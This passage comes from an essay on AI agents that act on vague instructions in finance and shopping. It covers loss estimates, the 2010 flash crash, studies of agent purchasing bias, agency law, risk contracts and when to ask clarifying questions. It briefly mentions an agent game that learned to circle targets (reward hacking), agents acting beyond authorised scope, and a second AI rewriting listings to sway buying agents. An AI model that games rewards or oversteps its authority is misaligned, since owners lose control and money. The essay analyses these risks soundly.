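Many users would rather have a sensible guess than a question. Someone who asks for a chart doesn't want to approve its colours, and an agent that behaved like Llama under the strong prompt would interrupt them far too often. People also stop reading interruptions when too many are needless. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic gives this as a reason for a mode with fewer requests.

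That figure measures how often people click "yes", not how often "yes" is right. A user may approve because the action is fine or because it is the fortieth request that day. Approving a command also doesn't settle what the instruction meant. If an agent asks for permission to sell index futures, the owner might approve the order without learning that the agent had considered put options.

The objection is strongest for tasks where the possible readings lead to nearly the same result or where the user can easily undo it. In LHAW, agents gained almost nothing from asking when they could already infer what was missing. Agents could save their questions for choices that might be harmful or hard to reverse, but the agents in UnderSpecBench acted almost as readily when a mistake could not be undone as when it could.

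## What a wrong reading costs when the agent can move money

An agent may act even when a mistake would be hard to undo, so a principal should estimate the possible loss before giving it access to an account. Most of the information for this estimate comes from the earlier steps, which produced the list of readings and the share of test runs in which the agent chose each one. The principal has to add which reading was intended.

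### Estimating the loss in advance

The calculation has four steps:

1. Write down the intended reading. If the principal can't choose one, repeat the calculation for each candidate.
2. For every other reading, work out how much worse off the principal would be than under the intended one, in several market situations.
3. Multiply each shortfall by the share of runs that took that reading and by the probability of the situation, then add up the results.
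4. On a separate line, record the largest loss that the agent's permissions allow, however unlikely it seems.

Let *q*ₛ be the probability of situation *s*, *p*ᵣ the share of runs that took reading *r*, and *V*(*r*, *s*) the result in dollars. If *r*\* is the intended reading, then

expected loss = Σₛ *q*ₛ Σᵣ *p*ᵣ max(0, *V*(*r*\*, *s*) − *V*(*r*, *s*)).

Suppose the owner of the $10 million portfolio wrote "hedge if needed" and meant "hedge half of it with index futures." The table shows how the ten invented test runs split between readings and compares each reading with the intended one, in dollars. All the figures are illustrative.

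| Reading | Share of runs | Market falls 10% | Market unchanged | Market rises 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures on half (intended) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts | 0.5 | 200,000 worse | 200,000 worse | 300,000 better |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 500,000 worse | 0 | 500,000 better |
| Weighted shortfall | | 200,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

If the owner thinks the fall and the rise each have a 25% chance, the expected loss is 0.25 × 200,000 + 0.5 × 100,000, or 100,000 dollars. If the owner had meant the puts instead, the expected loss from the same ten runs would be only 37,500 dollars, because the agent's default would be what the owner wanted half the time.

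The "max" in the formula excludes lucky gains. Counting them would cut the estimate by more than half, since both wrong readings do better than futures in a rising market. But an owner who asks for a hedge has chosen to give up some gains in exchange for smaller losses, so an accidental gain in a good month is poor compensation for missing protection in a bad one.

The worst case needs its own line because it barely changes the average. Suppose that one run in a hundred makes the units error from the earlier example and shorts ten times too many futures. If the market then rises 10%, the portfolio loses 4 million dollars. That result is 4.5 million dollars worse than with the intended hedge, but it adds only about 11,000 dollars to the expected loss. An owner who saw only the total expected loss, roughly 110,000 dollars, might not realise that one order can lose 40% of the portfolio.

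Test runs are a poor guide to such errors. Even 59 runs without a mistake are compatible with an error rate of almost 5%. At that rate, this one mistake would add about 56,000 dollars to the expected loss. It is safer to work out the worst case from the agent's permissions, by finding the largest order the broker would accept from this account.

### Why mistakes with money are expensive

Someone who orders a slide deck from an agent can look at it before paying, and risks only the fee. When an agent trades or exchanges currency, the user has to release the money before anyone can check the result, and risks that capital as well as the fee. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast and argues that sensible users who can't limit the loss will delegate only small tasks.

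Agents also trade faster than most owners check their accounts, so an agent that misreads an instruction at ten in the morning can place several more orders based on the mistake before the owner looks at lunchtime. The owner can trade out of an unwanted position, but may need the recipient's cooperation to recover a payment sent to the wrong person.

Borrowing multiplies losses. If an account holds assets worth *L* times the owner's own money, a return of *r* on the assets changes the owner's money by a fraction of about *L* × *r*, before interest. With 10 million dollars of the owner's money and 20 million borrowed, *L* is 3, so a 10% fall costs the owner 3 million dollars and a fall of one third costs all 10 million. The lender will usually force a sale before then, which makes a temporary loss permanent. An instruction that doesn't mention borrowing leaves the agent to decide how much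 to borrow, and therefore how much its other mistakes can cost.

An agent that misreads a standing instruction may also repeat the mistake every month. If a firm offers the agent to its customers, the same mistake may occur in thousands of accounts.

### The sell order of 6 May 2010

In one well-documented case, a large mutual fund group gave a conventional trading algorithm an order that lacked important limits. To hedge its shares, the group started a program at 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010 to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, without regard to price or time.

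CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* is a reconstruction of the day by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators. Their summary, which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints in edited form, gives the following sequence for the futures market:

1. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much, were the likely buyers of the first contracts. They accumulated about 3,300 more than they had sold.
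2. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce that position. In the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the total volume.
3. Because the sell program's target was a share of volume, it responded to the busier market by selling faster. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.
4. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell a further 1.7%.
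5. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and soon began to recover.

Step 4 shows why volume was a bad guide. Those 27,000 contracts were about 49% of trading in those seconds, so total volume was roughly 55,000 contracts, and 9% of that is about 5,000. The rule therefore required selling thousands more contracts in response to trades that had brought in almost no new buyers.

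The program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., while prices rose quickly. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, which implies that it sold the other 40,000 in around six minutes. In an earlier sale, the same fund group took more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts, using a combination of manual orders and several algorithms that factored in price and time as well as volume.

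The trouble spread to individual shares. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically, and some firms withdrew from the market. Customers who had placed orders to sell at any available price then sold at "stub quotes", token prices that dealers post far from the market because they must always quote something. In twenty minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. Prices ranged from a penny or less to $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades but let those less than 60% away stand.

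The staffs of the two regulators concluded that automated execution of a large sell order can trigger extreme price movements in a stressed market, especially if the algorithm ignores price. They did not blame the whole crash on this order. Worries about European debt had unsettled the markets all day, and buy orders for E-Mini contracts had already fallen 55% since the morning. The program sold 35,000 contracts, less than half of the more than 80,000 that longer-term investors sold net between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. The staffs also treated the withdrawal of trading firms as a separate crisis in individual shares. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

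The algorithm had a complete rule and followed it, so it didn't misread anything. But the fund group hadn't set a minimum price or a minimum time for the sale. Even without those limits, a human trader might have slowed down on seeing the price collapse. A language-model agent told to "sell 75,000 contracts as a hedge" would have to decide for itself how to carry out the sale, and it could choose this same rule.

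### Losses that average out and losses that add up

An owner who hedges half of a 10 million dollar portfolio would sell about 90 E-Mini contracts at their 2010 value, far too few to disturb the market. Matching the order of 6 May would take 820 such owners hedging at the same moment. If their agents all ran on one model and read the same news, a shared default could be enough to make them sell at the same time without communicating.

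Suppose a broker runs agents for 1,000 clients, and each client faces a 10% chance of a misreading that costs $10,000. The expected total loss is $1 million, whether or not the mistakes are independent. If they are independent, about 100 clients will suffer one, and the total will usually fall between $800,000 and $1.2 million. If all the agents share a default that is either right or wrong for everyone, there is a 90% chance of no loss and a 10% chance of losing $10 million, which could bankrupt a broker who has set aside only $1.2 million.

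Most real cases lie between these extremes. If σ is the standard deviation of one client's loss, *N* the number of clients and ρ the correlation between any two clients' losses, the standard deviation of the average loss is

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*).

When ρ is 0, this shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. When ρ is 0.1 and *N* is 1,000, it is about ten times as large as with independent losses, and adding clients barely reduces it further. Even a mild tendency to misread instructions in the same way therefore removes most of the benefit of having many clients. Independence makes the total predictable but doesn't reduce the expected loss.

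The example also leaves out the effect on prices. When agents make unrelated mistakes, some buy what others sell, and their orders partly cancel. When they share a mistake, they all trade in the same direction and get worse prices, so the loss per client rises with the number of clients. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues for this reason that the danger to markets depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how varied they are and how tightly firms connect the models' decisions to execution. Gong's market model is theoretical, though, and the paper's empirical part is exploratory and doesn't test the whole model.

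### What agents buy when nobody says what they want

Shopping experiments provide more direct evidence, because researchers can give different models the same vague request. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and asked agents to find "a good" product in one of eight categories, such as fitness watches, staplers or washing machines. They told each agent that the customer had no particular requirements and that it should judge what would suit a typical person. The agent saw eight products in two rows of four and put one in the cart.

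The models made different choices from the same products. When buying a fitness watch, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. In some categories, the models mostly bought a few products. No model chose the Amazon Basics or Arrow stapler, for example, so a customer who preferred either one would not have gotten it.

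To find out what drove the choices, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of the shop page for each category. They shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" at random. They fitted a standard statistical model of choice to the results. The table shows the estimated chance of purchase after a single change, for a product that an agent would normally choose 10% of the time.

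| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label added | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label added | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

A product's position on the page is harder to defend as a reason to buy it than a shop's recommendation. All three models preferred the top row. Moving a product there from the bottom row made up for roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only a 17% increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 also favoured the leftmost column, and Claude the two in the middle. The effect of position largely remained when the researchers told the agents to ignore it, and it also persisted when the agents received a plain list of products instead of a page.

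Other tests separated these preferences from simple errors. When the listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, no sensible reading of the request could justify choosing another, yet Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%. But when the customer specified a budget, a colour or a brand, the newest models in the study almost never broke the instruction. Telling the agents to put price first also made them noticeably more sensitive to price. On this evidence, stating a preference protects the customer much better than a general warning about bias.

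A shared default can also change suddenly or attract people who want to exploit it. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's purchases shifted substantially between products, and its preference moved from the bottom row to the top. A customer making the same request would have received different goods. In another experiment, Allouah and colleagues had a second AI agent rewrite one seller's product description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. The rewrite had no clear effect three quarters of the time but produced large gains in the rest. One phone case's share of Gemini's purchases rose by 23.6 percentage points.

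The study can't measure how much the wrong readings cost. There were no real customers, so nobody knew which stapler was intended, and the agents couldn't open product pages to learn more. All the models are from 2025 or earlier. But the researchers repeated each task many times and randomised everything else, so the experiments do show that identical requests lead to systematically different purchases.

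### A trading contest with one run per model

In October 2025, the research firm Nof1 gave six models real money to trade. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the design of this contest, Alpha Arena. Each model received 10,000 dollars and minimal guidance, and traded on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid without human intervention. The contest lasted 17 days. These were the final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*:

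| Model | Final balance, dollars |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | 12,231 |
| DeepSeek | 10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,445 |
| Grok 4 | 4,208 |
| GPT-5 | 4,126 |

Together, the models turned $60,000 into about $42,300, and the best finished with almost three times as much as the worst. (*Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*, from the news site Jiemian, puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62%, while ForkLog's balance implies 59%.) The gap doesn't necessarily mean that Qwen understood the task better, or that GPT-5 has a dangerous default.

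With one run per model, we can't tell whether the results reflect interpretation or luck. Suppose an account's value typically moves by 10% a day, an illustrative figure for risky trading. Over 17 days, chance alone would give the returns a standard deviation of about 10% × √17, or 41%. Qwen's gain of 22% would be about half a standard deviation, and GPT-5's loss of 59% would be less than one and a half. Six copies of a single model could plausibly have produced a similar table. *Alibaba's Qwen3-Max Wins nof1 AI Crypto Trading Challenge With 22% Gain* reports that Nof1 itself called the season exploratory and warned that short-term returns may reflect randomness.

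A profit is also weak evidence that an agent did what its principal wanted. A principal who wanted modest, steady growth could be unhappy with Qwen's methods despite the gain. The contest is most useful for showing how large losses can be, since four of the six agents lost over 40% of their money in less than three weeks.

### Who bears the loss

When people act for others, the common law of agency decides which of their actions bind the principal, the person they act for. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this body of law to AI. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard American statement of that law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. An agent has actual authority to do something if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it done.

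The test depends on what the agent could reasonably understand the instruction to mean, whatever the principal privately intended. If an owner tells a human manager to "hedge if needed" and the manager sells futures on half the portfolio after a sharp fall, the manager could probably show that this was a reasonable reading, and the owner would then bear the loss. The result would be different if the owner had said "no futures", or if the manager had sold ten times as many futures as the portfolio could justify.

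This law fits AI agents badly because it assumes an agent that can consent to the relationship and hold a belief. It is unclear whose belief a court should examine when software placed the order. A court could ask what a competent human would have understood, but a model may have reached its reading through tendencies that no human manager shares, such as favoring the top row of a page.

Kolt also doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents will work on AI agents. A principal can pay a human manager a share of the profits, check the manager's work and sue if something goes wrong. An AI agent may make decisions that nobody can interpret, faster and in greater numbers than a person can review. It also has no savings to pay damages from, so any claim has to be against a person or company, such as the agent's provider.

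Kolt illustrates the uncertainty about an agent's authority with the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it must ask for consent, or whether it may hand part of the work to other agents. Kolt concludes that new technical and legal infrastructure is needed to make agents' activities visible and assign liability for harm.

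FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, warns in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act beyond the scope and authority that their users intended. The warning doesn't determine who pays in a particular case. According to Hua and colleagues, users of most current services pay the fee in advance and bear the remaining risk.

### Escrow, collateral and underwriting

Hua and colleagues propose shifting some of that risk by contract. Their Agentic Risk Standard, published in April 2026, sets rules for holding and releasing money when someone hires an agent. (Two of the authors work at t54.ai, the company whose code repository hosts the standard.) It borrows three arrangements from finance: escrow, in which a third party holds a payment until the work is done; collateral, which is money that the agent's provider deposits and may lose if the job fails; and underwriting,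 which is a promise to cover certain losses in return for a premium.

The paper follows a user called Andy, who wants an agent to change 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars:

1. Andy's assistant and the provider sign an agreement that fixes the task, the deadline, a fee of 2 dollars and the criteria for success.
2. Andy's side puts the fee into escrow.
3. The underwriter reviews the job. It asks Andy for a premium of 20 cents and the provider for 1 dollar in collateral.
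4. Once both have paid and Andy's side has approved, the system releases the 10 dollars. The provider's agent exchanges them and submits the bank's receipt.
5. An evaluator compares the outcome with the agreement. If the job succeeded, the provider receives the fee and gets the collateral back. If it failed, Andy gets the fee back, and if the policy covers the failure, the underwriter compensates him up to an agreed limit.

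If Andy refuses to pay the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, the job can continue only if Andy signs a statement accepting the full risk. The standard therefore makes clear who bears any losses, but that may still be the user alone.

Hua and colleagues don't prescribe how to set the premium, but they use a simple formula in their simulation. If *p* is the true probability of a failure that loses the money, the underwriter's estimate is

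*p̂* = *p*(1 − *fn*) + (1 − *p*)*fp*,

where *fn* is the rate at which it overlooks bad jobs and *fp* the rate at which it wrongly suspects good ones. For a job involving *M* dollars, the collateral is a share *c* of *M* that rises steeply with *p̂*. The premium is

*p̂*(1 − *c*)*M*(1 + λ),

where λ covers the underwriter's costs and profit.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent needs 200,000 dollars to buy puts and that 2% of such jobs fail and lose everything. The underwriter misses 10% of bad jobs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, so it estimates a failure rate of 1.8% + 4.9%, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. If *c* is 16% and λ is 0.2, the premium is about 13,500 dollars, but the owner's expected loss without cover is only 4,000 dollars. An owner who knew that and cared only about averages would decline the cover, while a very cautious owner might still buy it. Affordable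 cover for careful work therefore requires an underwriter that can tell good jobs from bad ones quite accurately.

The simulation follows 5,000 jobs with invented failure rates and simple rules for how users and providers decide. Hua and colleagues designed it to stress-test the mechanism and don't claim that it predicts real losses or prices. It also treats the jobs as independent, which favours the underwriter. If thousands of insured agents run on one model and share a default interpretation, one bad reading can produce thousands of claims on the same day. The underwriter would then need reserves to cover simultaneous losses, and would have to charge for those reserves.

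Compensation also depends on someone recognising that a failure occurred. Hua and colleagues intend their standard to work alongside systems that record a user's consent, such as Google's Agent Payments Protocol, where users approve either a specific shopping cart or, if they won't be present, a general purchase within stated bounds. The record can prove that an agent stayed within those bounds, but not which of the permitted purchases the user wanted.

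The evaluator has the same limitation, since it can compare the outcome only with the signed agreement. Puts and futures both satisfy an agreement to "hedge if needed", so an owner who meant futures has no claim if the agent buys puts. The owner would have a claim only if the agreement ruled out puts, and an agent that had read that restriction would have known not to buy them.

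## Deciding what to fix, what to leave open and when the agent should ask

An owner who wants a hedge in futures can rule out put options in one sentence, but only if the owner has thought of them. A principal can fix each gap on the list now by adding a term to the instruction, leave it to the agent, or require the agent to ask when the point comes up. Fixing a gap takes the principal's time in advance, leaving it open risks a wrong reading, and asking takes someone's attention and delays the action.

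### Why nobody can fix everything

Economists know this problem from contracts between people. A complete contingent contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reviews why people can rarely write one. Its example is a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably didn't mean to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

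Some gaps remain because nobody thought of the situation, and others because working out a term for every case would take more effort than it saves. Some terms would be useless because nobody could verify them later. If an owner wrote "hedge when investors start to panic", for instance, neither the owner nor a court could establish when the panic began. People also leave gaps on purpose. They may plan to renegotiate in a year, when they expect to know more, or rely on a judge to settle the point with better information.

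Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to reward functions, the scores that developers use to train an AI system. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle a group of targets without finishing the race. They conclude that such mistakes are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Their argument is by analogy and concerns training rather than instructions, but most of their reasons also apply to instructions, because an owner who writes one can't think of everything.

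The analogy with a human contractor is weaker for motives, because a contractor has interests of their own, while an AI agent is in principle built to pursue its principal's goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a conflict can still arise when the stated goal differs from the intended one. A default can have a similar effect. If it leads an agent to buy too many puts, the owner pays for them even though the agent gains nothing.

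Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply unwritten terms. An owner doesn't have to tell a human manager not to spread false rumours about a company before selling its shares. But a court usually fills a gap after a dispute has begun, whereas an AI agent has to fill it before placing a trade.

### Precise rules and vague standards

A principal can borrow some of these unwritten terms by using a legal standard, such as "reasonable" or "prudent". A standard names a quality the action must have and leaves the details to whoever applies it, as in "hedge as a prudent manager would for someone who retires in five years". A rule instead states its conditions in advance, as in "short futures on half the portfolio once the index closes 10% below its high".

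Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, uses a hypothetical investment agent to argue for standards. When its designers tell it to maximise the client's expected wealth at retirement, it takes enormous risks, because a small chance of a huge gain raises the average. When they tell it instead to maximise the probability of a comfortable minimum, a more capable version achieves this on paper, with assets whose price would collapse if the client sold them. Both goals leave out something that the client took for granted.

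Nay proposes telling the agent to act as a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to put a client's interests first. Courts have applied that duty to many kinds of dispute, so the word conveys more context than an owner could write into a prompt. This works only if the model understands the duty. On a test that Nay built from US court opinions, OpenAI's best model at the time scored 78%, its previous release 73%, and a model from 2020 27%, which was worse than guessing. Those scores are too old to describe current agents, and answering questions about past cases is easier than managing money in a situation that no court has considered.

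The main advantage of a rule is that people and software can check whether the agent followed it. A harness can compare an order with a dollar limit before sending it to the broker, and after a loss the owner can check whether the agent kept to the limit. A standard such as "prudent" allows no such check, and two competent managers may disagree about what it requires. It also leaves the choice to the agent's defaults, so two models may apply it differently.

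But rules can be less precise than they look. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce simple speed limits. Given the same driving data, the programs differed significantly in how many tickets they issued and for what. A speed limit doesn't specify, for example, how long a driver has to exceed it before getting a ticket.

A rule can also fail in a situation its author didn't foresee. The sell program of May 2010 kept following its volume rule while the price collapsed. An instruction to "sell without disturbing the market more than necessary" would have been harder to check, but it would have covered that case.

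Rules work better when a situation recurs often, a mistake would be large or permanent, and the boundary is measurable. The principal writes the rule once and then checks it with little effort each time. Standards work better when situations are rare and varied, because the principal would have to write dozens of rules that might never apply, and would still miss some situations. The case for standards is stronger if a mistake would be modest and someone can review it afterwards.

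An instruction can combine a general standard with a fixed limit. "Hedge as a prudent manager would, but never short more than 8 million dollars of futures" lets the agent use judgement and gives the harness a number to check. The owner then has to decide where to set the limit.

### How much freedom to give

The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in his 1977 thesis and a 1984 paper. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) describes a principal who benefits from letting an agent search among many options but must limit how far the agent pursues its own objectives. A small model of this kind can be solved exactly.

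Let θ be the share of the portfolio that the owner would want hedged if the owner knew everything the agent knows. The agent observes θ, but the owner knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the agent hedges a share *a*, the owner's loss is (*a* − θ)². The agent would like to hedge θ + 0.2, which is always 20 percentage points too much. The owner can't pay the agent to behave differently and can only decide which actions to permit.

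**Fixed action.** The owner can ignore the agent's information and always hedge half, which is the average of θ. The average loss is

∫₀¹ (0.5 − θ)² dθ = 1/12 ≈ 0.083.

With full freedom, the agent always hedges 0.2 too much, so the loss is 0.2² = 0.040. It may even hedge 120% of the portfolio by shorting $12 million of futures against $10 million of shares.

**Freedom up to a cap of 0.8.** When θ is below 0.6, the agent still hedges θ + 0.2. When θ is higher, the agent would like to exceed the cap and settles for 0.8. The average loss is

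0.6 × 0.2² + ∫₀.₆¹ (0.8 − θ)² dθ = 0.024 + 0.0053 ≈ 0.029.

The square root of each loss gives a typical error in dollars. On $10 million, this error is about $2.9 million with the fixed action, $2.0 million with full freedom and $1.7 million with the cap.

To find the best cap, call the agent's bias *b* and the cap *c*. For caps between *b* and 1, the average loss is

*L*(*c*) = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + (*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³)/3.

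Its slope is *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*, so with a bias of 0.2 the best cap is 0.8. This cap never does harm, because the hedge is at most 20 points from the right one for any θ. When θ is between 0.6 and 1, the hedge is closer than the agent's own choice. A cap of 0.7 would sometimes leave a gap of 30 points.

A more biased agent should get less freedom. When the bias reaches 0.5, the best cap is also 0.5. The agent always wants more than that, so the owner has in effect fixed the action.

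The owner might wonder whether a cleverer permission, such as allowing only 0.3 and 0.7, would do better than a range. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates a test for this by Alonso and Matouschek (2008). Take the agent's preferred action at θ, subtract the average of what the principal would want over all situations up to θ, and multiply by the probability of being at or below θ. If the resulting function is strictly convex, the best permission contains no action, a single action or an unbroken range. Here the function is

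*T*(θ) = θ(θ + 0.2 − θ/2) = θ²/2 + 0.2θ.

Its second derivative is 1, so it is strictly convex and the owner can't gain by punching holes in the range.

#### What the model assumes

The model assumes that the agent knows the right action and that the owner knows the agent's bias, but neither assumption is safe when the agent is a language model. Suppose the agent acts on an estimate of θ with a random error that is unrelated to θ and has standard deviation *s*. The expected loss from full freedom is then 0.04 + *s*². When *s* exceeds about 0.21, the agent's estimate is too inaccurate to justify that freedom, and the owner does better by always hedging half.

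To estimate the bias, the owner can write down the hedge they would choose in each of several frozen situations, run the agent repeatedly in each one, and compare its average hedge with theirs. They should repeat this after changing models, since Buchanan and Foster found different attitudes to risk even between two models from the same company.

If the owner knows the size of the bias but not its direction, a range from 0.2 to 0.8 works for either direction. The upper limit constrains an agent that hedges too much, and the lower limit constrains one that hedges too little. By symmetry, the average loss is 0.029 in both cases.

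Other assumptions are harder to relax. The squared error makes a mistake of 40 points four times as bad as one of 20, but the owner may not feel that way about money. *Random Cap* (2026), which looks for permissions that guarantee a certain result against an adversary, relies on the squared error and a constant bias. It warns that its solution, a cap drawn at random, may fail when the bias changes with the situation, as it does for an agent that hedges sensibly in calm markets but overreacts in a crash.

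*Delegation without Priors* (2026) finds that a different kind of permission works when the bias is constant. The agent may take one fixed default action or choose within a range, but nothing in between, and the limits of the range are random. For example, an owner might let the agent do nothing or hedge between 30% and 80%, but forbid tiny hedges, which take effort and protect little. Few owners would want to set the limits at random, but in both papers the agent still has some freedom within limits.

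Simple limits can also do fairly well in more complicated settings. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* reports that finding the best set of permitted actions is computationally hard in a much more general model by Khodabakhsh and colleagues (2018). But if the agent's bias meets one condition, a simple threshold gets at least half of the best possible payoff.

The actions an agent may take without asking form a basic delegation envelope. Before any other action the agent must stop or ask, and asking is sometimes worthwhile even when the action is permitted.

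### When a question is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's reading is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong reading and *c* the cost of a question. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, and asking a question would use 20 dollars' worth of the principal's time. If an error would cost 500 dollars, the expected loss from guessing is 150 dollars, so the agent should ask. But if an error would cost 40 dollars, the expected loss is only 12 dollars, so the agent should proceed. Guessing and asking have the same expected cost when an error would cost about 67 dollars.

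An answer doesn't always prevent the error, since the principal may reply "whatever you think best". If *r* is the probability that the answer prevents the error, the agent should ask when *r* × *p* × *L* > *c*. With *r* at 10%, even for the 500 dollar error, the agent should ask only if the question costs less than 15 dollars.

The cost of asking includes any losses while the agent waits for a reply. The owner of the 10 million dollar portfolio faced an expected loss of 100,000 dollars from misreadings of "hedge if needed", compared with 20 dollars for the time to answer a question. Suppose the owner takes a day to reply, and there is a 2% chance that the market falls 10% in the meantime. If it fell, the missing hedge on half the portfolio would cost 500,000 dollars. That averages 10,000 dollars, so asking is still worthwhile. If the chance of such a fall is 25%, waiting costs 125,000 dollars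 on average, more than the expected loss from misreadings. The agent would then do better to act on its best guess and ask afterwards, provided the owner has allowed it to.

The same arithmetic applies to choosing among all three options. In the table, fixing a gap in advance takes 50 dollars of the owner's time, a question costs 20 dollars, and a guess is wrong 30% of the time. The costs are in dollars a year, and all the figures are illustrative.

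| Gap | Fix now | Ask each time | Leave to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes up every month, error costs 500 | 50 | 240 | 1,800 |
| Has a 10% chance of coming up, error costs 500 | 50 | 2 | 15 |
| Has a 10% chance of coming up, error costs 40 | 50 | 2 | 1.20 |

The owner should settle the monthly gap in advance, require the agent to ask about the rare and expensive one, and leave the rare and cheap one to the agent. Requiring a question works like a plan to renegotiate, since the owner spends time on the gap only if it arises. If the harness saves the answer, one 20 dollar question could replace the 50 dollars of preparation for the monthly gap.

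But the "ask" column is realistic only if the agent notices the gap. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models asked at least one question in 52%, 23% and 0% of their sessions on incomplete office tasks. An agent that never asks will make its own choice wherever the owner expected a question. If a wrong guess would have serious consequences, it's safer to fix the gap in advance, even if it is unlikely to come up, unless tests have shown that the agent asks about it.

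### How agents can choose their questions

To follow the rule, an agent has to estimate how likely its reading is to be wrong and find a question whose answer would help. One approach is to compare possible solutions. Kobalczyk and colleagues have the agent do the following:

1. Generate a varied sample of solutions that fit the instruction.
2. Generate several candidate questions.
3. Work out how each question would be answered if each solution were the intended one.
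4. Score each question by how evenly its answers divide the solutions, minus the cost of asking it.
5. Ask the question with the highest score, add the answer to the instruction and repeat.

Before any deduction for the burden of asking it, a question's score is the entropy of how its answers split the possible readings, calculated in the same way as for repeated runs. Take the five readings of "hedge if needed" listed earlier: do nothing, short futures on half, short futures on all, buy puts, or sell half the shares. "Should I trade at all?" separates one reading from four and scores 0.72 bits. "Should I use futures?" separates two from three and scores 0.97. "Which of these five do you want?" scores 2.32, the maximum, but the owner has to study all five. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore favour questions with few answers that split the solutions evenly.

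The first test of this approach was a guessing game about animals, using GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. In each round, the agent listed 20 candidate animals and five questions, then asked the question that split the candidates most evenly. It found the right animal sooner than an agent that simply wrote a question. A second version did significantly worse when it weighted the animals by the model's own probabilities instead of treating them as equally likely. The animals the model rated most likely were a poor guide to the one the other player had in mind, just as an agent's default is a poor guide to what an owner wants.

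The method also improved results on 48 programming tasks from each of two collections when it asked four questions per task. The gain was smaller for the more capable models, which wrote better questions unaided. All the models tested are now old. The method doesn't decide whether an instruction needs a question or when to stop asking. It also counts readings without weighing their consequences, so a question about an option's expiry date could outscore one about borrowing. An agent that handles money should weight the readings by what a mistake would cost.

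#### Separating a hard task from a vague request

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) proposes a way for an agent to decide when to ask. A single confidence score may be low because the task is difficult or because the request is vague, and only a vague request calls for a question. Matsnev's prompt therefore makes the agent give two ratings at every step. Before choosing an action, the agent rates how underspecified the request is, from 0 (fully specified) through 0.5 (an unstated preference probably exists) to 1 (critical details are missing). After choosing, it rates its confidence in the action. The agent must ask if the first rating is 0.5 or more.

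Matsnev tested five models on two sets of 100 tasks, one in a simulated web shop and one in a simulated household. About half the requests lacked something, such as a product's colour or the place to put a mug. When an agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version. Precision is the percentage of tasks an agent asked about that were incomplete, and recall is the percentage of incomplete tasks that it asked about.

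| Model | Shop, precision | Shop, recall | Household, precision | Household, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.7 | 10.5 | 93.8 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 54.7 | 70.0 | 59.1 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 69.4 | 82.9 | 73.7 | 60.9 |
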